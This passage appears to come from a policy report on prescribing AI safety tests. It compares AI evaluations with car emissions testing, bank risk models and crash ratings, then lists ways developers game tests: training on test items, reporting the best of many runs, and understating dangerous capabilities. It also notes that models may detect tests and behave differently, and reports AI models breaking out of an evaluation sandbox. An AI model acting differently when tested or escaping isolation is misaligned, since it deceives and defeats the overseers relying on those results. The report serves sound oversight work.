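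Both methods work best when the new version is the old one with faulty items repaired and harder items added. They cannot recover differences between models that a saturated test did not measure. If ten models all scored about 99% on version 1, a conversion gives them all about the same score on version 2, however much they differ. The methods also cannot make scores comparable when the test starts to measure something different. A regulator who moves from single prompts to long conversations, or from conversations to work with tools, should treat the results as a new series and run both tests side by side for about a year.

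### Is it too early to prescribe a test?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks standard claims are premature for one risk, the loss of human control over AI. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of their other claims about this risk are too vague to verify.

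Cotra would therefore put more effort into producing evidence than into verifying claims. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for varied ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Competing companies could then copy methods that work, scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which investigators were lenient. Cotra eventually wants shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but thinks this investigative work has to come first.

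NIST took a similar view of AI testing in general. The standard proposed in its *Outline* (2025) would define terms and help organisations choose suitable methods, but would not prescribe them, because the field was developing "too rapidly". The *Outline* adds that evaluation results hold only for a limited time and that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria. NIST planned to submit its draft to the private committees that write international standards, where NIST would have no more say than other contributors.

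The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry body, supported this approach in its reply. It contrasted a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs and risks are well understood, with a general-purpose model, whose dangerous abilities are hard to specify in advance. This is a real difficulty for anyone writing a fixed test, though the Forum's members also have an interest in keeping control of their own tests. The Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models in an appendix, and for international standards suited to these models.

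The case for prescribing tests sooner is that people already make high-stakes decisions using results that nobody can compare. Anthropic writes that safety evaluations inform its decisions about whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards to release it with. Regulators and customers have to rely on much the same results. A common test with known faults might still serve them better than private tests whose faults they cannot see. Waiting also makes some comparisons impossible, because models that were never tested in the same way can't be retested once their developers have withdrawn them.

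This argument is much stronger for some tests than for others. People largely agree on what counts as helping someone build a chemical weapon, so a common test of refusals is feasible now, and Artificial Analysis has already built one. For loss of control, Cotra's objection seems right. A prescribed score could give false assurance, and companies might focus on the score and neglect the open investigation that the field needs. A rule could reduce these risks by requiring developers to publish the records of their runs with the score, and by setting no pass mark until there is evidence that the test predicts something.

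The timing also matters less if the test is easy to replace. A law can set the duty to report and name the body that writes the test, but leave the test itself to a separate document with a version number and a review date. China's standard already works partly this way, since companies should update their question banks every month. Under a common test, the regulator would write the updates instead, announce each new version in advance and publish the anchor results that link it to the last one. This would require a permanent staff of testers, and a regulator without one would probably end up enforcing an outdated test.

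## What happened when other industries prescribed a test scenario?

Car makers, banks and sellers of investment products have had to calculate or report results on a scenario that someone else wrote. Car buyers can also consult crash tests that an outside body runs. Researchers could later check the car test results against fuel records and accident data, whereas AI tests have mostly not been checked against real-world data.

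### The European driving cycle

Until 2017, the EU measured a new car's fuel use and CO2 emissions on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the car drove on rollers in a laboratory. Testing in a laboratory made results repeatable and easy to compare. But according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), a research organisation, the procedure dated from the 1980s and its designers had not originally meant it to measure fuel consumption.

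In 2009 the EU attached penalties to the official test result. New cars had to average no more than 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2015, and carmakers met this target two years early. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, taken from drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine tests. Real emissions exceeded the official figure by about 8% for cars from 2001 and by 39% for cars from 2017. Over that period the official average fell by 30%, while the estimated real average fell by only 10%.

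The makers all drove the same cycle but had a lot of freedom in how they set up the car. The rollers have to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road, and each maker supplied its own values for this, which were lower than those independent organisations measured. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that traced more than a third of the gap to the makers' values, and another that traced more than half to tolerances in the laboratory procedure. Air conditioning, which uses fuel on the road, stayed off during the test. The gap tended to jump when a maker launched a redesigned model, so changes in how people drive do not explain its growth.

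Most of this was apparently legal. *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen* (Van Overstraeten, 2024) reports that EU auditors found manufacturers had exploited loopholes in the test requirements. A carmaker that declared realistic values was at a disadvantage because its competitors could meet the same target more cheaply.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's case involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and came to light through American regulators. The company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

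Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The EPA wrote in its notice to the company that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Fixing every detail of a test makes the results more comparable, but also makes the test easier to recognise.

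Two routine checks missed Volkswagen's defeat-device software for years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that carmakers had to retest their own cars after sale, and that the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring diesel cars on the road, in a study for the ICCT. A BMW diesel in the same study met its emission targets, so the standard was achievable. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix.

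The American system trusted manufacturers to test their own cars, but Yacobucci points out that the European system relied more on government testing before sale and did not catch Volkswagen either. An independent tester who follows the published procedure exactly will get the same false result as the manufacturer, so it took a different test to expose the software.

Regulators drew that conclusion too. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software and told manufacturers that it might require additional tests. The EU made road tests of nitrogen oxide emissions mandatory for most new cars from September 2019. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty.

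### The replacement test

In 2017, the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), designed to be closer to real driving. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry meters that record their fuel use. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used data from these meters and German drivers' fuel logs to measure the gap between official and real-world values under the new test.

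| Cars first registered in | Official test | Source of real figures | Real emissions above official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEDC | Drivers' logs | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Drivers' logs | 12% |
| 2021 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 19% |
| 2021, plug-in hybrids | WLTP | Fuel meters | 265% |
| 2023, plug-in hybrids | WLTP | Fuel meters | 401% |

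The new test cut the gap for ordinary cars by almost three quarters, but it has been growing again. The meters show a larger gap than the logs, probably because the meters cover more company cars, which tend to have larger gaps than private ones.

The gap also affects comparisons between makes. From 2021 to 2023, it averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault, excluding plug-in hybrids. If a Toyota and a Renault both have an official figure of 120 grams and each is typical of its make, they would emit about 131 and 151 grams on the road. American authorities publish fuel figures adjusted for real driving, which the ICCT considered very accurate on average, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. But an average correction would not help buyers choose between these two cars, because adding 18% to both official figures would give 142 grams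 for each.

The official test for plug-in hybrids is inaccurate mainly because it assumes people drive more of the distance on electricity than they do. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the test assumes that 80% of the distance is electric, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner rarely charges the car and drives only 20% of the distance on electricity, the real figure is 120 grams, four times as high, even if the maker did not cheat. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, but the car industry's association is pushing to cancel the change, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*.

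The change of test also gave carmakers a temporary reason to report higher emissions. The Commission had proposed that makers cut their emissions by 2025 to 15% below their own 2021 level on the new test, so a high starting figure would make the target easier to meet. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that the Commission's research centre examined 114 sets of data and found that declared WLTP values averaged 4.5% above measured ones. Under the old test, declared values were typically about 4% below measured ones. The UK Climate Change Committee's *Fake emissions tests cheat consumers and the environment* (2018) also reports evidence that makers tested cars with depleted batteries and without the systems that switch off an idling engine.

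If a maker's true emissions are 100 and it declares 104.5, a 15% cut takes it to 88.8, so it has to reduce real emissions by only 11.2%. Volkswagen and PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, denied inflating their results, according to the AFP story *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018). Commission officials proposed basing future targets on measured instead of declared values, and requiring makers to set up the car identically for both tests. A disclosure rule for AI would create the same incentive to misstate the baseline if it judged each model by its improvement on the last one.

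The fuel meters may be the most important reform. The latest official dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans, according to the European Environment Agency, so the Commission can now track the gap between laboratory and real-world figures from year to year. It must also assess whether, from 2030, it could adjust each maker's results for that gap. Díaz and colleagues think this correction could start in 2027. Until a correction starts, the EU's targets depend on the laboratory figures alone. From 2018 to 2023, the official average for cars other than zero-emission ones fell by 16%, while the estimated real average fell by 1%.

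### One portfolio, fifteen banks

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. The amount required is proportional to their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier positions count for more. Large banks may use their own models to calculate the trading part of this total. Suppose two banks have identical portfolios and €10 million of capital each. If one bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of €100 million and the other's gives €150 million, they report capital ratios of 10% and 6.7%. An investor would think the first bank safer, although the banks differ only in their models.

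The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, wanted to know how much of the difference between banks' risk figures came from their models. Its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an exercise in which 15 international banks calculated risk figures for the same hypothetical portfolios. On some measures, one bank's figure was 3% of the median and another's was more than 2,500%, according to the Risk.net article *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*. These are extremes for individual measures, and a bank's total capital requirement would vary much less if errors in different parts of it offset each other.

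The Basel Committee repeated the exercise with more complex portfolios and found that results typically varied more as complexity increased. Investment Executive, a trade publication, reported that modelling choices were a significant cause. The Committee cautions that hypothetical portfolios show how much results could differ, but not how much they do differ for banks' actual portfolios.

In AI testing terms, the Committee set the test items and each bank used its own harness. The results were not comparable, but the exercise was useful because it revealed a problem that readers of the banks' own reports could not have measured. The Committee had also examined those reports and found the quality of disclosure insufficient.

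The exercise could not show whether any bank had chosen its model to get a low figure. Banks had a motive, since a lower figure means a lower capital requirement. They also had discretion beyond their models, because the rules that applied to a position depended partly on whether the bank said it intended to trade it. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* calls this criterion subjective and difficult to police.

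The Committee recommended better public disclosure and a narrower range of modelling choices, and set out to revise the trading rules. By then the problem extended beyond the trading figures. A paper published by the information service Better Regulation says that investors had lost confidence in capital ratios calculated under the earlier Basel standards, and cites the Committee's finding of a "worrying degree of variability" at the peak of the financial crisis.

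### The EU's investment scenarios

The EU prescribed both the scenarios and the calculation for PRIIPs, which are packaged investments such as funds and some insurance products. Sellers had to give retail investors a short document showing what their money might be worth at three future dates in four scenarios (stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable). They were not allowed to show the product's past performance, according to the *PRIIPs Position Paper* by Better Finance, a group that represents investors.

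Under the formula, the seller used past returns to estimate the distribution of possible returns at the end of the recommended holding period, and took the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as the unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios. The European Supervisory Authorities (2019), the EU's financial supervisors, explain that the stress scenario came from a separate model. The data covered only about five years, which was a problem because the years before 2018 had been good for shares.

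Deloitte's *PRIIPs* applied the formula to a world share index with data up to December 2017. In the moderate scenario, €10,000 grew to €14,705 after five years, €46,630 after 20 and €217,239 after 40. All three figures correspond to growth of about 8% a year, so the formula projected the returns of five good years over four decades.

The less hopeful scenarios inherited the same optimism. As a rough check, assume that the index's yearly returns vary with a standard deviation of 10% and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 10th percentile after five years is then

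14,705 × exp(−1.28 × 0.10 × √5) ≈ €11,000.

The "unfavourable" scenario would have shown a 10% profit. Only the stress scenario would have given an investor much indication that shares can lose money over five years.

No seller had to manipulate anything to produce these figures. Two documents written at the same time were comparable only in that they used the same formula. An investor who chose the fund whose scenarios showed higher returns was largely choosing the one that had done better over the previous five years. Better Finance (2018) quotes the economist John Kay, who called the method "a triumph of pseudoscience over common sense".

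The supervisors agreed that the figures could give investors inappropriate expectations, and in February 2019 they recommended a warning about the figures' limitations, according to Mondaq's *The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) recommendations on changes to the PRIIPs KID*. A warning was quicker to add than a new formula, but it left the misleading numbers in place. The supervisors consulted on a revision in 2019 and tested new versions on consumers, but their draft of June 2020 was not approved.

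The European Commission (2021) amended the rules so that the scenarios would not give an "overly positive outlook" after a long run of good years. For most funds, the unfavourable scenario is now the worst result the investment would have had over at least ten years, as Investment Week's *PRIIPs* explains. A ten-year period ending in December 2017 includes the 2008 crash, which the five-year period missed. The method still relies on past performance, but an investor is much less likely to see a profit labelled as an unfavourable scenario.

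### Crash tests by an outside body

Euro NCAP, a consortium of European agencies, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings for buyers. It sets the impacts, conditions and scoring, and revises them over time. Because it also runs the tests itself, car makers can't choose a favourable set-up, as they could under the NEDC.

The ratings seem to be informative about serious harm. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* reviews several studies of actual accidents. Lie and Tingvall examined collisions between two cars and found that the risk of severe or fatal injury differed significantly between cars with different Euro NCAP ratings, but the risk of minor injury did not. Strandroth and colleagues found that pedestrians hit by cars with better pedestrian ratings had less severe injuries.

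These are correlations, and some of the effect could come from differences in the cars' age or weight, or in how people drive them. *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, a German study, reports that it is still unclear how well findings from laboratory pedestrian tests hold on the road.

A rating may also be a poor guide to injury risk for people or crashes outside the test. *Side impact motor vehicle crashes* studied adults in the back seats of American cars hit on the side where they sat. Serious or fatal injuries affected 1.9% of those in cars rated good for side crashes, 8.2% in acceptable cars, 3.2% in marginal cars and 1.6% in poor ones. These are not Euro NCAP ratings, and the sample had only 411 people, so each group probably contained just a few serious injuries. The figures don't support assuming that the ratings predict injury risk for back-seat passengers,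 though they are too weak to rule it out.

Carmakers have an incentive to design for the crash test because safety helps sell cars. To do well, a car has to protect the dummy inside it, and most ways of doing that should also protect a person. But a carmaker could strengthen a car only where the test hits it, which is one reason to change the impacts from time to time.

### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

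How much detail a regulator prescribed does not explain the outcomes. The investment rules prescribed almost everything, yet the results still misled people. Regulators learned a good deal from the Basel exercise, which prescribed only the portfolios. This was partly because the exercise was diagnostic and its results did not directly set any bank's capital. If they had, banks would have had a reason to tune their models to those portfolios.

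How a company could improve its result mattered more. The cheapest way to get a better crash rating is often to build a safer car, but a maker could lower its NEDC figure without improving the car, by changing the values used to set the test rollers. Before prescribing an AI test, a regulator could have an independent team spend a few weeks trying to raise a model's score without making the model safer. If the team can do this easily, developers will be able to do it too.

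Evidence from outside the test made the largest difference. Drivers' fuel records revealed the NEDC gap, and the Volkswagen fraud came to light because researchers drove the cars on the road. Researchers could likewise check crash ratings against accident records. Banks had no such reference, so their exercise could show that the models disagreed but not which was right. Investors learn what a fund returned only after they have invested.

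Even good evidence did not lead to quick reform. The ICCT reported a growing gap in 2012, but cars kept getting NEDC approvals for years, and WLTP became compulsory for all new cars only in September 2018. Regulators who routinely collect real-world data, as the EU now does with fuel meters, at least don't have to wait for someone else to prove that the test has failed.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Unlike the others, Euro NCAP informs buyers and does not itself impose penalties, so its better record might be due as much to lower stakes as to better testing.

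### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI models change much faster than cars. The gap under the NEDC took 16 years to grow from 8% to 39%, and the WLTP took about three years to phase in. OpenAI's best score on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 rose about eightfold between July and September 2026. If a regulator took three years to replace an AI test, nobody would still be using the models that the new test was designed for.

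The behaviour of AI models is also much more open-ended. A car's CO2 emissions are a single quantity that a meter can record, so the EU can calculate how far off the official figure is. A developer could similarly check a sample of real conversations for harmful answers and report the rate alongside the test result. But automatic graders make mistakes, and users' privacy limits how much outsiders can verify. The method doesn't work for catastrophic risks. Researchers could validate crash ratings against records of thousands of people hurt in accidents, but a test for help with biological weapons is meant to prevent such harm from ever happening.

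AI is easier to test than cars in one respect, because a crash test destroys the car but a model can be run again and again. A tester can give the same model thousands of variations of a scenario and look for a sudden change in behaviour when an irrelevant detail changes. Such a check might well have exposed Volkswagen's software, which relied on a few signals such as the position of the steering wheel.

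The threat of a penalty may work less well for AI models. Volkswagen had to write and install software that detected the test, and prosecutors could hold the company responsible for it. An AI model may detect a test from cues its developer does not know about, and behave differently without anyone having intended it to. The developer could then submit a false result in good faith, which a penalty would do little to prevent.

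## How can developers game a prescribed scenario, and what prevents it?

European carmakers lowered their official emissions figures mainly through how they set up the test. An AI developer can do that too, but it also controls what its model learns before the test, how often it runs the test, and which version of the model it releases afterwards. At each stage, it can improve its result without improving the model. Some of these methods are common practice and some happen by accident, so a rule that only punished proven cheating would miss most of them.

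### Training on the test

The most direct method is to train the model on the test items, which contaminates the test. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the effect on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model averaged 42.5% on six tests after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% when it was trained instead on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six tests. On two of the tests, the contaminated model beat one trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

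Contamination also happens by accident. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects that many companies use as training data. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks that were in their training data.

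If every model has been trained on the test items to about the same extent, all the scores rise together and the ranking barely changes. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested this by comparing 47 publicly released models' results on the original items of four tests with their results on paraphrased versions. A model that relies on memorised items rather than skill should do better on the original wording. The rankings on the original and paraphrased items were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places.

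That is reassuring about accidental training on test items, but much less so about cheating, which helps one model and not the others. Xiao and Cheng also had data on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, one such model fell 10 places when tested on the paraphrases instead, and another, trained more aggressively, fell 17. The 47 public models were also fairly old, from about the time of Llama 3, and no law depended on their scores.

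A developer that knows about this check can train on paraphrases instead of the original wording. Models trained this way passed the check because they scored worse on the original wording, by 9 points after a correction for difficulty. Testing them on newly written items revealed the training, with a gap of 33 points between their scores on the paraphrases and on the new items.

Training on imitations of the scenario is harder to forbid, because it looks like ordinary training. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site. As this data's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena,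 which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by an AI, so the gain is weak evidence of how real users would vote. That is a fair defence of the website, but a prescribed scenario would be much more like ArenaHard than like live voting.

A developer can pass a safety test by repairing only the behaviour that the test checks. Suppose Aster's model complies with 20 of the 200 harmful requests when the user presents them as scenes from a novel. Aster trains it to refuse requests that mention a novel, and the 20 failures disappear, but a user who mentions a film script still gets the answer. Volkswagen's software similarly made its cars clean only under test conditions. Aster may still honestly believe that it has fixed the problem, since one purpose of a safety test is to find faults for developers to repair.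 A regulator can check whether it has by testing the model on new harmful requests presented as fiction.

### Secret, fresh and randomly drawn items

Keeping the test items secret prevents a developer from training on them, at least until the first test. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways that answers reach a model, and argue that a secret test set blocks only the first.

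| What the model has access to | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The item | A published question is in the training data | Keep the items secret |
| The item's source | A secret medical question comes from a published case report | Write items that combine several sources |
| A later event | The model "predicts" a discovery that its training data describes | Ask about matters still open when training ended |
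| The pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Change names and numbers, and compare the scores |
| The answer, during the test | The model finds the solution in a file or on the web | Isolate the test and read the record of the run |

The last row depends on the individual run, so a test's designer cannot rule it out in advance. A developer that leaves internet access on may benefit without having trained on anything. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the break-in gave the models an answer key.

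It is also hard to keep a test secret, because the large developers run their models on their own servers and a tester has to send them the questions. Singh and colleagues note that a company hosting its own model on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt users send it. Aster could, in principle, know a regulator's secret test once its first model had taken it. The regulator could forbid Aster to keep the prompts and then audit its records, or it could run the model on computers whose data Aster cannot read. The second option protects the test better but is riskier for Aster, which would have to hand over a copy of the model.

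Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test items. OpenAI found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified by examining the tasks, and such faults could remain in a secret test for years. A regulator can reduce this problem by showing the items to a few independent reviewers and publishing them once it stops using them. It can also publish some items and hide others, as MLCommons, an industry consortium, does in its safety benchmark.

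Test items don't need to be secret if the tester writes them after the model's training has ended. But such items are expensive, and once they are public, later models can train on them. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that gain may be real progress, but when items are public, testers can't tell progress from exposure.

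The hardest items may stay useful for longer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that items written by specialists in controlled settings are less likely to leak, so a few difficult questions provide much of the useful information in an ageing test. Relying on those alone would make the result imprecise, since 50 such items and a score of 50% give a standard error of 7 percentage points.

With a large pool, a tester can draw new items at random for each round. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 harmful requests and uses 200 at a time. Birch's model complies with 30% of them. After the first round, Birch trains the model to refuse all 200 requests it saw. If the regulator used the same 200 again, Birch's rate would fall from 30% to zero. With a new draw, only about four of the 200 would be familiar, and the expected rate would fall by 0.6 points. After ten rounds, though, Birch would have seen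 about 18% of the pool and could lower its rate by more than five points, so the regulator has to keep adding requests. The requests must also be varied. If a program generated all 10,000 from 50 templates, Birch would only need to learn the templates.

If each developer gets a different random draw of test items, comparisons are less precise, because one set may be harder and the tester can no longer compare the models request by request. The regulator can avoid this by giving every model in a round the same draw. But developers release models on different days, and the later a company takes the test, the more time the items have had to leak. Fixed testing dates would help, though a company that released a model between two dates would have to wait or publish an older result.

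### Choosing the best of several results

A developer that never sees the items can still take the test several times and report the best result. Suppose it has *k* equally good variants of a model, and each score differs from the true value by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best score is

true value + σ × c(k), where c(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

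Here φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Φ(x) is the share of its area below x. For ten variants, c is about 1.54. With an error of 2 points, the expected score of the best of ten is about 3.1 points above the true value, even though all ten are equally good.

| Number of results to choose from | Expected gain with an error of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
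| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

A developer that reports only its best result gets most of the gain from the first few attempts, so it doesn't need many. In the report's first example, the lowest of Birch's ten results was 30%, while the outside institute found 33%. That 3-point gap is about what one would expect from choosing the lowest of ten results with a standard error of 2 points.

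Readers cannot tell from a published confidence interval that the developer reported only the best of several results. A 95% interval around the best of ten results misses the true value about 22% of the time instead of 5%, almost always because it is too favourable.

A test of 500 items has an error of roughly 2 points. If all the variants answer the same items, only the differences between runs count, and these are usually smaller. The calculation also assumes that the variants are equally good, which is rarely true. If their true quality also varied by 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten would be expected to score 4.4 points above the average variant. Half of that gap would arise because the developer would tend to pick a better model, and half would be luck.

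### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test private variants of their models on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the scores of the ones they dropped. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

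LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's confidence intervals, so the difference was noise. That is correct, because each score had a standard error of about 11 points and the gap was only 17. But a company that picks the higher score still benefits from the noise. With the same standard error, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high on average.

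LMArena estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is also plausible, because more votes mean less error. The paper's simulations are less useful for estimating the gain's size, because they show about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena also objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

Neither party was neutral. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had submitted models to the site, as the paper acknowledges. LMArena was defending its own rules. It said it had published its policy in March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that an early version of this reply didn't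 address what happens when a company can submit dozens of models and pick the best one.

LMArena's best argument is that the advantage fades as users vote after the release, because those votes played no part in the selection. If a score combines 3,000 votes from before the selection with 3,000 from after it, an initial bias of 11 points falls to 5.5. LMArena said that when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A disclosure based on a single test adds no later results, so the whole bias stays in the published figure.

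### Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 combined selection with substitution. The company advertised that Maverick, a Llama 4 model, had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena and ranked second. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in the fine print that the tested model was an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, not the model that the public could download.

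LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policy in response, though The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken the rules. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. A social media post quoted in the article puts it in 32nd place.

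Meta also faced rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on test items. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and blamed the uneven quality users saw on software that still needed to stabilise. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. His account concerns the choice of models, so it does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

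A rule requiring developers to use the same checkpoint for every test would have stopped both practices. Meta could still have published the chat version's score, but only under a different name and next to the released model's score.

### Registering tests and reporting every run

Medical researchers register a trial before it starts so they cannot quietly drop an unwelcome result. An AI developer could similarly tell the regulator in advance which checkpoint it will test, under what conditions and how many times, and then publish all the results or their average. An average of ten runs has no upward bias and is more precise than any single run.

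Singh and colleagues recommend something close to this for Chatbot Arena. The site would permanently publish every variant's score and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. The limit alone is a weak defence, since the best of three still gains 1.7 points in the table above, and a company could submit three more the following month. Publishing every score matters more, because readers can then see how much choice the developer had.

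These rules work only if the regulator can count the runs. If the test is public, Birch can run it a hundred times in private, register the variant that did best, and report one "first" attempt. With secret items and an outside tester, every attempt leaves a record, so the two defences depend on each other.

Requiring developers to report everything can also harm safety. Developers test unfinished models to find problems, and they may do so less often if each bad result becomes public. It would be better to let them practise freely on a separate set of items and register only the final test. The developer picks its best variant however it likes, and the tester runs that variant once more on new items. The final score then reflects any real improvement but not luck in the practice results. This requires a second set of items and a few more days before release.

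### Releasing something else

A developer can release a model that differs, perhaps only slightly, from the one it tested. OpenAI was criticised for running its dangerous-capability tests on near-final versions of o1 rather than on the version it released. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, replied that the later changes were minor and would not have made the model significantly more capable, so they did not require new tests, according to NBC Los Angeles. He conceded that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

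Heidecke may well have been right about o1, but accepting the argument means trusting the developer's judgement of which changes matter. Rerunning a short prescribed test on the final version would settle the question quickly. A full set of dangerous-capability tests takes much longer, so it is more reasonable to run it on a late checkpoint and repeat only a sample at the end.

A developer can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the model. Suppose Aster's product gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in the official test. Customers then complain that its filter blocks too many harmless questions, so Aster loosens the filter and the rate rises to 5%. The 2% figure was accurate when Aster disclosed it but is now out of date.

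The defence is to test the product people actually use, more than once. An institute can buy access like any other customer, without telling the developer. Each test needs enough requests to distinguish a real change from chance. With 200 requests per test, a rise from 2% to 5% between tests would be only 1.6 standard errors, which chance could explain. With 1,000, it would be 3.7 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

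A developer may forbid harmful requests in its terms of use and close the account that the institute uses to check the released model, so the law would have to protect the tester. A customer account also gives no access to the model without its safeguards. To check that version, an auditor could compare the stored files of the tested and released models. This takes minutes, but the auditor would still have to confirm that the company's servers run those files.

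OpenAI has promised to update its web page of safety results periodically, not just at each launch, according to NBC Los Angeles. The company still chooses which tests appear there and runs them itself.

### When a low score is the good result

A developer gains by making its model look weak on a test of a dangerous capability. It can do this without falsifying anything, by giving the model less time, fewer tools or a plain prompt and reporting the result.

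The number of attempts allowed per task can determine whether a model reaches a safety threshold. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete half the tasks in a cyberattack test, but doesn't set the number of attempts. A developer's model that completes any given task 10% of the time scores 10% with one attempt per task. With ten independent attempts, it completes 1 − 0.9¹⁰ of the tasks, or 65%. The 65% figure is closer to the risk, because an attacker can usually try again. But the developer can publish the 10% figure, describe its method accurately, and avoid the stronger safeguards.

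Readers often can't tell how much effort the developer put into elicitation. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, about half released by organisations and the rest evaluation papers. Only 13% of the documents reported the elicitation budget. That figure is approximate because the coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, but it fits the earlier audit, in which most results were reported without basic settings.

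Secret items don't help here, since Birch isn't trying to raise its score. Reporting an average of all runs can make matters worse, because it hides the one set-up in which the model succeeded. For dangerous capabilities, a rule should require the highest score anyone obtained, with a list of what they tried.

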